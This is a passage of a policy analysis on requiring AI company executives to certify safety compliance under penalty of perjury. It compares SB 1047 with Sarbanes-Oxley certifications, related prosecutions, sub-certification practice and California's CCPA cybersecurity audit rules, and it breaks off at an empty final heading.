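The main argument for the oath is that it makes the officer ask questions before she signs. If Cole faces prison for a false certificate, she has a reason to request the release records, where she will see that the third model has no test result. She can then have it tested. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone going to court. The best reply is that, under *Von Tiedeman*, an honest belief protects her however she came by it. A cynical lawyer could advise her to ask just enough questions to form a belief and then stop. The duty to list the materials she reviewed would have made that harder.

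The oath also gives safety staff some leverage over people who outrank them. A safety lead who cannot block a launch can still write to the signing officer that a biology test is missing and remind her that she will have to swear to compliance at the end of the year. The officer then cannot plausibly say she didn't know. Companies could respond by discouraging such memos or sending them to someone else. SB 1047 partly guarded against this by requiring that officers receive quarterly reports of staff complaints, though it could not make anyone write a complaint.

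Another argument is that a signature identifies one responsible person. In a large company, the engineer who skipped the test, the manager who missed the gap and the executive who set the launch date can each say that someone else made the decision. This is a good reason to require a signature, but it doesn't show that the signature should be under penalty of perjury, because the enrolled text named the same officer without requiring an oath. That officer may also be the wrong person to hold responsible, if the chief executive insisted on the launch and left the chief technology officer to sign.

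The oath threatens the executive personally, since she would have to serve any prison sentence for perjury herself. A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and its managers can weigh that cost against the revenue from an early launch. In July 2024, Anthropic preferred to deter companies by making them liable if a poor safety protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This would give a company a reason to write a good protocol, but the damage from an attack that killed thousands of people could far exceed what the company could pay. The officer who misled the state might also have left the company with her shares by then.

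*Hagen* suggests that the usual reply, that prosecutors could not prove what the officer knew, is too pessimistic. Johnny Hagen, a highway patrol officer, had signed tax returns that omitted money his wife had embezzled. The jury had no confession, but inferred that he knew about the money because he had made large cash deposits and bought a horse trailer for about $4,000 in cash. The Supreme Court upheld his convictions for a tax offence closely related to perjury, although the trial judge had defined wilfulness too loosely. Executives at an AI company leave at least as much evidence of what they know, in release approvals and messages to staff. Such evidence would help convict Adams and perhaps Cole, but Baker and an honest Diaz would still not be guilty.

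### Reasons not to

Many of the duties in SB 1047 were matters of opinion more than fact. Two experts who read the same test results may disagree about whether a developer took "reasonable care", and a16z complained that the industry had no standard measures of AI safety for companies or auditors to use. Anthropic's experience with its own framework is better evidence of the problem, because the company wanted the framework to work. Its leaders, including the chief executive, spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If the people who wrote the rules were unsure what compliance meant, an officer could hardly swear to it with confidence.

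The vagueness of a standard like "reasonable care" mostly protects the officer who signs, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove she knew the company had not met it. In the parts of the certificate about risk, the oath would have added little except perhaps longer lists of remote dangers. Legislators could have required the oath only for plain facts, such as whether staff ran a particular test, and let the officer give her assessment of risk unsworn. None of the main letters in the dispute proposed this.

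The threat of perjury may lead some signers to avoid learning about problems. An officer who suspects that a test went badly, for example, has a reason to avoid the person who ran it. Section 125 helps only if the prosecution can show that she was aware of her own ignorance. The duty to list what she reviewed helps more, but her staff could still give her a file with nothing alarming in it. An independent auditor who chooses which files to examine is probably the best remedy, which is one reason to use audits and certificates together.

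A company might also shift the blame downwards by having a junior manager with no power over launches sign. SB 1047 prevented this by requiring the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. But a senior officer could still collect signed assurances from her staff and point to them when something went wrong. A deputy who forged a log, as in Baker's case, deserves the blame, but it is less fair to blame an overworked engineer who signed a form about a rule that nobody had explained to her. The financial reports that American executives have had to certify since 2002 give some evidence of how such chains of signatures work in practice.

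Able people may refuse a job that requires signing the certificate. Wiener's comparison with tax returns does not fully answer this concern, because a taxpayer vouches for her own money while the signing officer vouches for the work of hundreds of people. The executive who takes an oath most seriously could be the first to turn the job down, and the company might replace her with someone bolder. In the 2024 letters this was only a prediction, and a16z, which expected a "chilling effect" on developers, did not name anyone who had declined a job over a sworn certificate. Very high pay would presumably overcome many people's reluctance, and an executive who refuses to sign because the tests are missing is doing what the law intends.

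Finally, prosecutors may never bring a case. Brookings thought the phrase "penalty of perjury" mainly reminded people to tell the truth. Yet prosecutors do sometimes use perjury law against people who file false forms, as in *Hedgecock*. A jury convicted the mayor on twelve counts of perjury and one of conspiracy, and the judge gave him three years' probation, including a year in the county jail. The Supreme Court reversed the perjury convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the omissions were material.

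Brookings also reported the opposite fear, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company she disliked. Both fears could prove justified. If cases are rare, a prosecutor who brings one has wide choice over whom to pursue, and a famous AI executive would be a tempting defendant. In California, elected district attorneys bring most felony cases, so the person deciding whether to prosecute might not have been the Attorney General or anyone who understood the technology. The strict test of knowledge would probably have protected an innocent officer from conviction, but not from a long investigation. Legislators could have reduced this risk by reserving such prosecutions for the Attorney General.

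### Other ways to reach the officer

Filing a false statement may have remained illegal after the oath was removed. Calvin referred to existing law on false documents without naming it, and Brookings described it as civil liability. However, section 115 of the California Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false or forged instrument for filing in a public office. Von Tiedeman's original trial, over the forged deed, was for this kind of offence. Judges have disagreed about which documents count as "instruments". In *People v. Powers* (2004), an appeal court included fishing records that the law required people to file with the state.

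If a court had treated a statement of compliance in the same way, Adams could still have gone to prison under the enrolled version of SB 1047. The others would have been in less danger because section 115 requires the person to know that the document is false, and section 125, which might have applied to Cole, is in the chapter on perjury.

American food and drug law goes much further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Park had not lied about the rodents, and he said he had relied on subordinates to deal with them. The Court held that an officer can be guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation and he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing he was powerless to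 prevent it. Park was fined $250, though the offence can carry up to a year in prison.

Under this rule, an officer gains nothing by staying ignorant, because prosecutors don't have to prove what the officer knew. It is also harsher on people who try to comply. Baker might be guilty even though his deputy deceived him, unless he could show that no reasonable system of checks would have exposed the forgery. The rule works best when a violation is easy to recognise, as when an inspector sees rodents in a warehouse, but experts may disagree for years about whether a model posed an unreasonable risk.

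Britain took a middle course with its senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. A bank must get the regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager, and must file a statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine her or ban her from such posts, but it must prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime took effect.

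If legislators had written each rule into SB 1047, the four officers would have fared roughly as follows:

| Officer | Perjury | Rule in *Park* | Senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams knew of the missing test | Guilty | Guilty | Liable |
| Baker's deputy deceived him | Not guilty | Guilty unless he was powerless to prevent the breach | Liable only if he should have checked further |
| Cole did not check | Guilty only if she was aware that she did not know | Guilty if she could have prevented the breach | Probably liable |
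| Diaz honestly misjudged the risk | Not guilty | Guilty only if releasing the model broke the law | Liable only if he had not taken reasonable care |

The British rule fits Cole best, and regulators have used it against someone rather like her. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. He had not made sure that the bank properly tested a supplier's assurances that the supplier was ready. The regulators did not have to prove that he lied, but they had to know enough about banking to say what a careful manager would have done, and they had years of rules and past cases to draw on. California would have had to build that expertise for AI, and the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the office most likely to acquire it.

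## Sarbanes-Oxley: what signed certificates did in financial reporting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, and since that summer the chief executive and chief financial officer of each American public company have had to sign a certificate personally vouching for every quarterly and annual report. The same law created a public board to oversee auditors and told auditors to examine companies' internal controls. Finance therefore has a much longer record with audits and certificates than AI does, but Congress introduced the certificates and the new audit rules so close together that it is hard to tell what the signatures achieved by themselves.

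### Why Congress made executives sign

Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in late 2001 after using complex partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books. The telecommunications company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002. It had recorded at least $3.8 billion of operating expenses as long-term investments, which let it report a profit of $1.5 billion for 2001. Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, compare Congress's response with the one it made after the bribery scandals of the 1970s, when it required companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls. In 2002 it made chief executives personally responsible for accurate reporting, hoping to deter those who took part in accounting fraud or chose not to notice it.

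Before Sarbanes-Oxley, anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false report could already go to prison for up to ten years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004). Executives also had to sign the annual report. The new certificates mainly removed the excuse that the accounts were somebody else's job.

The Yale law professor Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that Congress acted in a panic. A House committee had rejected compulsory certificates by one vote in the spring. Senate Democrats put them in their own bill, and both houses passed the final law as share prices fell and an election approached. Romano's main complaint was that legislators ignored research showing that several of the Act's other rules would not work, but hardly any research existed on certificates.

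The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, had already gone further than Congress would. In June 2002 the SEC (2002) ordered the top executives of 945 large companies to certify "in writing, under oath" that their latest reports were complete and accurate. For 691 of these companies, the statements were due on 14 August. Executives at 16 of them filed explanations or altered wording instead of the required certificate, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news site. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced that the exercise had achieved its objectives, but at that point he could show only that executives at about 98 per cent of the companies had signed. They might have signed because their accounts were sound or because they had little to lose by signing.

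### Two certificates for one report

The SEC required the oath only once. The permanent certificates under the Act are unsworn, and each officer signs two because Congress wrote overlapping requirements into sections 302 and 906.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the report | To the officer's knowledge, it has no material misstatement or omission and fairly presents the company's finances | It fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects |
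| Claim about internal controls | The officers are responsible for them, have evaluated them, and have told the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and certain frauds | None |
| Enforcer | SEC, in civil or administrative proceedings | Justice Department, in criminal court |
| State of mind | Negligence may be enough | The officer must know that the report falls short |
| Maximum prison term | None | 10 years, or 20 if the officer acted wilfully |
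| Maximum criminal fine | None | $1 million, or $5 million if the officer acted wilfully |

The regulator learns more from the section 302 certificate, because the officer describes her own work as well as the result. She can't truthfully sign it if she has never evaluated the company's controls, even if the accounts turn out to be right. SB 1047 later similarly required the signing officer to explain how she had verified compliance.

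Section 906 shows that legislators can make a false certificate a serious crime without mentioning perjury. The longer of its two maximum sentences is 20 years, compared with five for federal perjury. The section's main author, then-Senator Joe Biden, worried that an executive might escape it by filing no certificate. The Justice Department replied that it could use the older securities law to prosecute an executive who wilfully failed to file. Biden put the department's letter on the Senate record in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*.

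### HealthSouth and the acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth ran the largest American chain of rehabilitation hospitals. Investigators accused the company of inventing at least $1.4 billion in earnings from 1999 onwards. Two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in March 2003 to crimes that included violating the new certification rules. That October a grand jury indicted Richard Scrushy, the company's founder and former chief executive. The revised indictment of 2004 contained 58 counts, three of them for false certification under section 906.

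Scrushy asked the court to throw out those three counts, arguing that the phrases "fairly presents", "in all material respects" and "willfully certifies" made the law too vague to follow. Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the challenge in November 2004 in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*. She wrote that auditors had used "fairly presents" for years and that courts had long experience deciding what is material. She also compared section 906 with the law against signing a false tax return under penalties of perjury, which prosecutors had used since 1954.

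The law survived partly because Bowdre read it strictly. Since prosecutors had charged Scrushy under the higher tier, they would have to prove that he knew the reports were materially false, knew that the law forbade him to certify them, and specifically intended to break it. On that reading, the lower tier would apply to an executive who knows that the accounts are false but does not realise that signing is a crime, though few chief executives of public companies could plausibly claim such ignorance.

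In 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of all of the roughly three dozen charges it considered. According to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, prosecutors had "a wealth of evidence" and a series of finance executives who had pleaded guilty. One lawyer blamed the number of charges, since jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form. Another pointed out that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, it would naturally have convicted him of false certification too.

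That second remark explains why the certificate helped the prosecution so little. Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, and the certificate proved only that he had vouched for them. To show what he knew, they relied heavily on former subordinates, and a juror may well wonder whether people who have admitted to fraud are blaming their boss in the hope of a shorter sentence. The certificates did give prosecutors an extra charge against Owens and Smith, who worked more closely with the figures.

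### Later prosecutions under section 906

Prosecutors had more success against Jeffrey Wilson, the chief executive of Imperial Petroleum, an Indiana company. A subsidiary bought biodiesel from other producers and resold it as its own to collect government incentives. Wilson, like many accused executives, said he had not known about the scheme. The Indiana Lawyer's *Convictions upheld in Imperial securities fraud scheme* reported that the other defendants pleaded guilty and testified against him. After eight days, a jury convicted him of all 21 counts, including wrongful certification. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and ordered to pay about $16.5 million in restitution. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions, according to Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2018).

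Insiders who had admitted guilt testified against Wilson, as they had against Scrushy, but the jury convicted Wilson, so an executive's denial does not always succeed. But the jury also found that Wilson had lied to the company's outside accountant and to government investigators. His sentence covered all of these crimes together, and he might well have received the same term without the certificates.

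David Gibson's case is more troubling for anyone who wants to apply section 906 to AI. Gibson was chief financial officer of Wilmington Trust, a bank that financed construction projects. The bank didn't count a loan as past due after its final repayment date if the borrower was still paying interest and the bank was renewing the loan. Such loans piled up after the 2008 financial crisis. At one point the bank reported $8.5 million in past-due loans, out of $296.6 million of loans that had matured without full repayment. A jury convicted Gibson of fraud, false statements and three counts of false certification.

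The Third Circuit reversed the certification convictions in *United States v. Harra* (Justia, 2021). According to the opinion, neither the SEC nor the Federal Reserve had defined "past due" for loans like these, and another bank regulator's website had told lenders that a loan was not past due if the bank had extended it, even informally. The court held that when a rule is unclear, prosecutors must prove either that their reading is the only reasonable one or that the statement is also false under the other reasonable reading. Proving that Gibson privately believed he was lying would not have been enough. The judges ordered his acquittal on the false-statement and certification charges and sent the fraud and conspiracy charges back for a new trial.

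### How rarely the SEC relied on section 302

Civil enforcement should have been easier, because the SEC does not have to prove a crime. But Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, reviewed more than two decades of enforcement and concluded that the SEC had largely neglected the certification rule. They argue that the rule covers careless officers as well as dishonest ones. Yet the SEC had never brought a case against an officer solely for certifying carelessly, and had apparently brought only one solely for knowingly certifying something false.

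*Unflexed Muscle*, a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, counts fewer than two dozen actions from 2020 to 2024 that accused a chief executive or finance chief of breaking the certification rule. The SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone. Most of the accused officers worked for small companies, and the summary describes enforcement against executives of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent". The SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud case. It settled many claims based on carelessness, but when an officer contested the case, it also alleged fraud.

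A low number of cases cannot show whether certificates deter lying, because a perfect deterrent would leave no false certificates to prosecute. The SEC's use of the rule is better evidence. Even when the agency believed a company's accounts were false, it seldom treated the signature as the main offence. Its staff may have thought that fraud was the more serious charge, or that careless signing was not worth a trial. Either way, an executive at a large company had little reason to fear a penalty for signing without checking.

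Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive named Kushner signed both a filing and its certificate without reading either. This is almost the same conduct as that of Cole, the invented officer who signs without asking whether staff ran the tests. But the complaint also alleged that Kushner's company had filed forged auditors' reports, so it is little evidence of whether the SEC would pursue an honest company whose chief executive doesn't read what he signs.

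Courts also took a long time to settle what the rule meant. One trial judge ruled that the SEC could sue officers who filed no certificate but not those who filed a false one, and the Ninth Circuit did not correct this until 2016, according to Justia's *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). The certificate is even weaker for investors who sue. In 2023 the Second Circuit treated section 302 certificates as statements of opinion, according to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023). The investors in that case lost because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved what they signed or had made no meaningful inquiry.

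Section 304 of the Act does not require the SEC to prove what an officer knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief give back bonuses and profits from selling shares. The Ninth Circuit held in the same 2016 case that this applies even if the misconduct was someone else's. An officer like Baker, whose deputy deceives him, would not go to prison but could lose his bonus. Companies seem to have adapted, however. Romano cites a 2004 study that found that, after the Act, they cut chief executives' incentive pay and raised their fixed salaries, which the SEC could not reclaim.

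Enforcement has weakened further since the period covered by Steinberg and Steinberg's count. The SEC started ten accounting and auditing cases in 2025, 68 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. When a penalty depends on a regulator's priorities, enforcement can decline without any change in the law.

### Whether the signature changed the accounts

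The earliest tests used share prices. If investors learn something new about a company from a certificate, the price should move when the company files it or misses the deadline. Romano reviewed two such studies. Both were of the sworn statements the SEC required in 2002 rather than the later certificates under the Act, so they are the closest evidence from finance on what an oath adds.

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied 902 companies, 22 of which failed to certify. They found no significant change in share prices for the companies that certified or for those that failed to, and no unusual trading in the shares of the 22. Hirtle, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 42 bank holding companies, all of which certified on time. Their shares rose when they certified, but the rise was significant only for those that certified early.

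Romano thought both results might be right. The 22 companies were too few for a strong test, and many, such as Enron and WorldCom, were already notorious, so investors learned nothing when they failed to sign. Banks' accounts are harder for outsiders to read, so an early signature may have reassured people. She suggested making certificates optional, so that companies that would benefit from them could choose to sign. That might suit investors, who can sell their shares in a company that doesn't sign, but people whom a dangerous AI model might harm can't avoid the risk that way.

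As Romano acknowledged, neither study could show whether having to sign made executives behave better. Researchers would have had to follow the accounts for years to find out, and by then other parts of the Act had also taken effect. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) grouped the Act's benefits under restatements, early warnings, reporting quality and earnings management (the practice of adjusting accounts to reach a desired profit). But these were benefits of a whole package of reforms, so an improvement in any of them would not show that the signature had caused it.

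The most important rival explanation is section 404, which requires managers to publish an assessment of their internal controls and an outside auditor to give an opinion on it. If a company requires two people to approve every large payment, an officer who must certify the controls has a reason to ask whether staff follow the rule. An auditor checks a sample of payments for both approvals, and can find a failure that the officer never suspected.

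Researchers can partly separate the effects of certificates and control audits because the two started at different times. Officers of large companies began signing certificates in 2002, but their auditors did not start reporting on controls until late 2004. An improvement in between could not have come from the control audits, though it might have come from alarm among auditors and investors after Enron. In 2010, Congress also permanently exempted smaller public companies from the auditor's part of section 404. Officers of both exempt and non-exempt companies sign certificates, so comparing the two groups can show what the audit adds. Researchers cannot measure the signature's effect this way, because no similar group of public companies goes without one.

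Pozner, Mohliver and Moore argue that complying with a strict new law can make a company look trustworthy, and so partly protect it from the consequences of breaking that law. If they are right, a frontier developer that files its certificate every year might receive more trust after an incident than its conduct deserves.

### Sub-certification

Most public companies now back their executives' certificates with sub-certifications, internal statements that subordinates sign. In late 2025 the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, and the accounting firm EY surveyed 102 companies about sub-certification. According to EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026), 92 per cent required sub-certifications every quarter. Half collected between 11 and 30 signatures, and a quarter collected 51 or more.

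A good sub-certification can reveal a problem. At the hypothetical AI developer with the fixed set of biology questions, the signing officer might ask the head of testing to list every model released that year and the date staff tested each one on the questions. For the third model, the head of testing would have to either invent a date or leave a blank, which would warn the officer before she signed.

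If the officer asks only for a statement that "my team followed all applicable policies", the head of testing can sign it in good faith without checking anything. The officer then has another document to support her belief that all is well, and someone else to blame for the missing test. Collecting fifty such statements would protect her better than collecting one, but she would learn nothing more about the third model.

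Many companies in the survey seem closer to the second practice. About two thirds sent everyone the same questionnaire, whatever their job. The most common question, used by 85 per cent, asked people to acknowledge that they had complied with the internal controls in their area. Top executives were signatories at 71 per cent of companies, and ordinary managers at only 9 per cent. At 44 per cent, the process was separate from the committee that reviews what the company will publish, and only 3 per cent required signatories to take regular training.

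EY reported that many companies had never or rarely found a concern through sub-certification. Managers may fix errors before they sign, which would be a benefit the survey could not measure. One respondent said the process sometimes led to further discussion or to edits in draft reports. But about a third of companies had no formal procedure for examining a concern, so evidently many don't expect to find any. EY sells advice on these processes and so has an interest in finding them imperfect, though the companies described their own practices.

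The HealthSouth finance executives who pleaded guilty were the people whose assurances a chief executive would normally want. Better questions would not solve this problem, because executives who are part of the fraud will sign whatever the chief executive asks them to.

### Who checks the auditors

Enron and WorldCom had the same auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the accounting profession had largely supervised itself. The Act therefore created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits an American public company must register with it. The board's inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. They choose some of a firm's past audits, read the working papers and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. A poor result means the audit was weak, though the accounts may still have been correct.

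The board can also punish auditors. Over the 20 years to 2024, it completed 487 enforcement actions against 675 firms and individuals and imposed $94 million in penalties, according to Cornerstone Research. The average was less than $200,000 per action, which is very little to a large audit firm. The punishments probably had more effect on the individuals, who made up just over half of those punished, and on any auditor whom the board barred from the work. According to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*, the board completed fewer actions in 2025 than in any year since 2021.

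Congress also restricted the consulting work that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, fearing that an auditor would overlook bad accounts to keep a lucrative client. That danger exists even without consulting, because the client pays for the audit. Romano collected 25 studies of whether such work made audits worse. Fifteen found no connection, another found none among the largest firms, and three found that it improved audits. Six found harm, but the best known of those did not hold up when other researchers refined its methods. The studies relied on indirect measures, such as unusual accounting adjustments, so they could have missed an auditor who kept quiet about one important matter. Still, an AI law that banned consulting and did nothing else about auditors would be relying on one of the less well-supported parts of Sarbanes-Oxley.

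Even a diligent auditor can fail if the client forges the evidence. Lacey and colleagues report the claim that HealthSouth's auditor, Ernst & Young (now EY), missed the fraud because executives had created false ledgers. Federal law partly addresses this problem by making it a crime for an officer to lie to the company's accountant, and prosecutors used that law against Wilson. An AI auditor would also depend on the developer for records, in this case test logs and release records. A similar offence would cover the deputy who forges a log as well as the officer who signs the certificate.

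### What carries over to AI

The parts of Sarbanes-Oxley that concern conduct would transfer most easily to AI regulation. An AI executive can say whether she evaluated the company's release controls and told the board about their weaknesses, just as a finance chief can. A public body could inspect AI auditors' working papers without deciding for itself whether a model is safe. The state could also reclaim bonuses without proving what anyone knew, but it would need a clear trigger. In finance, the trigger is a company's correction of its published accounts. The nearest equivalent might be a developer's admission that it had released a model without a test its framework required.

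The harder problem is that AI developers and their auditors have no settled standard for what counts as adequate testing for a dangerous capability. Bowdre could uphold section 906 because accountants had spent decades working out what it means to present a company's finances fairly. Without a comparable standard, a criminal certificate about "unreasonable risk" would be more open to the challenge that Scrushy lost.

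Gibson's case suggests that prosecutors would struggle even if the law survived. Even in banking, an old and closely regulated business, regulators had not settled when a loan was past due. A frontier developer writes most of its own framework. If the company chose to promise "appropriate testing before deployment", an officer could argue that a limited release to business customers was not yet deployment. Under the Third Circuit's rule, her reading would only have to be reasonable, not the best one. She would have much less room to argue if a rule required staff to put a named set of questions to every model before anyone outside the testing team used it.

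Financial auditors can also compare a company's records with those of outsiders. If a company claims to have $10 million in the bank, its auditor can ask the bank. When a developer's log shows that a model failed to give useful instructions for making a weapon, no outside party holds a matching record. The auditor has to trust the log or run the test again, which requires access to the model.

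## California's privacy rules: sworn certificates now in force

The permanent certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley are unsworn, but California's privacy regulator has returned to sworn ones. Its rules require many companies that handle Californians' personal data to complete a cybersecurity audit every year and to assess the privacy risks of certain activities before starting them. For each duty, an executive must file a statement under penalty of perjury. The rules have been in force since 1 January 2026, but the first statements are not due until 1 April 2028.

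The California Privacy Protection Agency helps enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which voters amended in 2020. The Agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, according to the Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, and the Agency announced the approval the next day. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* describes the audit duty as the first of its kind in a general state privacy law.

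A company needs an audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its revenue exceeds the Act's general threshold and, in the previous year, it processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give smaller companies more time:

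| Annual revenue | Year the first audit covers | Report and certificate due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 2029 | 1 April 2030 |

### Who may carry out the audit

The auditor must be a "qualified, objective, independent professional" but may be one of the company's own employees. No auditor may help build or run the security programme under review. Auditors may recommend changes only as part of their findings. If the company uses internal auditors, the most senior one must report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity. That executive also sets the auditor's pay and carries out any performance review.

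The California Privacy Protection Agency originally wanted a company's board of directors to supervise its internal auditors, but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to the Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the Agency's replies to public comments, records a complaint that executives may be less independent than the board. Another commenter cited a survey in which over 90 per cent of companies already had a reporting line from internal audit to the board. The Agency replied that companies could still involve their boards. However, a company whose managers want a lenient audit is unlikely to do so voluntarily.

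The rules on evidence are stricter than SB 1047's were. The company must hand over everything the auditor requests as relevant and make good-faith efforts to disclose all relevant facts. The auditor may not base any finding mainly on managers' assertions, and so has to look at documents, run tests or interview staff.

The rules list 18 parts of a security programme, such as encryption, staff training and incident response, and the auditor assesses those that apply to the company. An earlier draft required the report to explain why any part did not apply. The Agency removed this requirement to save companies work, so if the report omits a part, a reader may not be able to tell whether the auditor decided it did not apply or forgot it.

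The report must describe in detail any weaknesses that the auditor thinks make a breach more likely, along with the company's plan and timetable for fixing them. The most senior auditor signs a statement that the review was independent and did not rely mainly on managers' word. Unlike the executive's certificate, this statement does not have to be made under penalty of perjury.

### What the officer swears to

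The signing officer completes a form on the Agency's website with the company's name and contact details, the audit period, and a statement that the company has completed the audit. The officer also certifies under penalty of perjury that everything in the form and filed with it is accurate, and that the company "has not made any attempt to influence the auditor's decisions or assessments".

Advisers disagree about what the certificate attests. Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) describes it as a statement that the company completed the audit as required. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits* adds a statement that the company did not try to influence the auditor. But the law firm Ogletree Deakins told companies that they must "certify compliance annually", and the legal blog Workplace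 Privacy Report also described the filings as certifications of compliance. *CCPA Update Cybersecurity Requirements Part 2*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, goes further, telling companies to certify both that they completed the audit and that they meet "the cybersecurity requirements".

Loeb & Loeb and Shook, Hardy & Bacon are right that the form contains no statement about how good the company's security is. The section that creates the form is titled "Certification of Completion". The audit rules also set no security standard for anyone to certify. The California Privacy Protection Agency told commenters that the rules "do not require businesses to implement certain cybersecurity protections or practices". The Act separately requires companies to have reasonable security, but the officer does not swear that the company meets that requirement.

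The other reading is partly right, because the company must have completed the audit "as required by this Article". If the auditor designed the login system, or the report omits weaknesses that the auditor considered dangerous, the company has not completed the required audit, and an officer who knows this cannot truthfully sign. An officer who signs therefore swears that the company followed the audit rules, but not that it met any security standard.

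An officer who mistakenly thinks she must swear that the company is secure has a reason to ask the auditor to soften a critical report. The oath is meant to prevent that kind of request, and once she has made it, she can no longer truthfully swear that nobody tried to influence the audit.

The distinction also limits what the public can learn. The Agency chose a claim that is easy to swear to, but the certificates can show only how many companies completed audits, not how many protected people's data well.

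The promise about influence is harder to make than the one about completion. It covers the whole company, so it is false if a manager whom the officer has never met put pressure on the auditor. An honest belief would protect her from a perjury conviction, but she would be wise to ask the auditor before signing. The wording is also so broad that, read literally, it covers a manager who shows the auditor that a draft finding rests on a misread log. Since the company must disclose relevant facts to the auditor, a court would probably allow honest corrections, but the rules do not specify how to distinguish a correction from pressure.

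The California Privacy Protection Agency justified the oath by arguing that it can deter people from filing false or incomplete information. It quoted a 1999 appeals court opinion on the purpose of declarations under penalty of perjury. The opinion explains why the law allows such declarations, but that is not evidence that they make executives more truthful.

### Who may sign

The signer must be on the company's executive management team and be directly responsible for its compliance with the audit rules. The signer must also have the authority to file the certificate and "sufficient knowledge" of the audit to provide accurate information, and must attest to meeting these conditions.

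A chief information officer who is also responsible for audit compliance can apparently sign the certificate. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the signer must be independent of the cybersecurity function, so that chief information officers cannot certify their own work, but the section on certificates contains no such rule. PYMNTS may have been thinking of the rule that an executive who supervises an internal auditor must not be directly responsible for cybersecurity. PYMNTS also suggested that companies collect sub-certifications, as they do in financial reporting, and check whether their liability insurance covers executives who sign.

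The Agency's first draft would have required a board member to certify that she had reviewed and understood the audit's findings. Companies objected to this too, and the Agency agreed to accept certification from an executive who knows enough to fill in the form accurately.

Cole, the invented officer who signs without asking anyone, would still be in trouble, because she would be attesting to knowledge of the audit that she presumably knew she did not have. But a slightly more careful officer could ask the auditor whether the audit was complete and whether anyone had interfered, and then probably sign without reading about any weaknesses. SB 1047 would have required the officer to list the materials she had reviewed.

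### When an audit finds serious gaps

Suppose an online pharmacy with $300 million in yearly revenue hires an outside auditor for 2027. The auditor finds that staff can open patients' prescription records with only a password, that 40 former employees still have working accounts, and that nobody has ever tested the backups. The report describes all three problems in detail. The pharmacy plans to fix them by September 2028, but its officer has to file her certificate by 1 April.

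She can sign truthfully because the pharmacy completed the audit, the report includes the weaknesses and the plan, and nobody pressured the auditor. The form does not require her to report the findings, so the Agency receives the same certificate it would get from a company with excellent security.

Now suppose the head of security persuaded the auditor to leave the 40 accounts out of the report, and closed them all the next day. The pharmacy is safer than in the first version, but an officer who knows about that conversation cannot truthfully sign the certificate.

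In the first version, if a thief uses one of the old accounts in June, the officer has not committed perjury. But the patients' lawyers may obtain a report showing that the pharmacy knew about the accounts and planned to leave them open until September. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that audit reports will become "key documents" in investigations and lawsuits after cyberattacks. The firm advised companies to run a mock audit with their lawyers first, to leave time to fix problems before the first formal report.

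Some companies asked for a legal defence for businesses that complete an audit in good faith and fix the problems it finds. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that the Act did not let it create one. A frank report can therefore hurt the company that paid for it, so managers have a reason to want a bland one. That incentive is the best argument for making the officer swear that nobody tried to influence the auditor.

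### What the Agency receives

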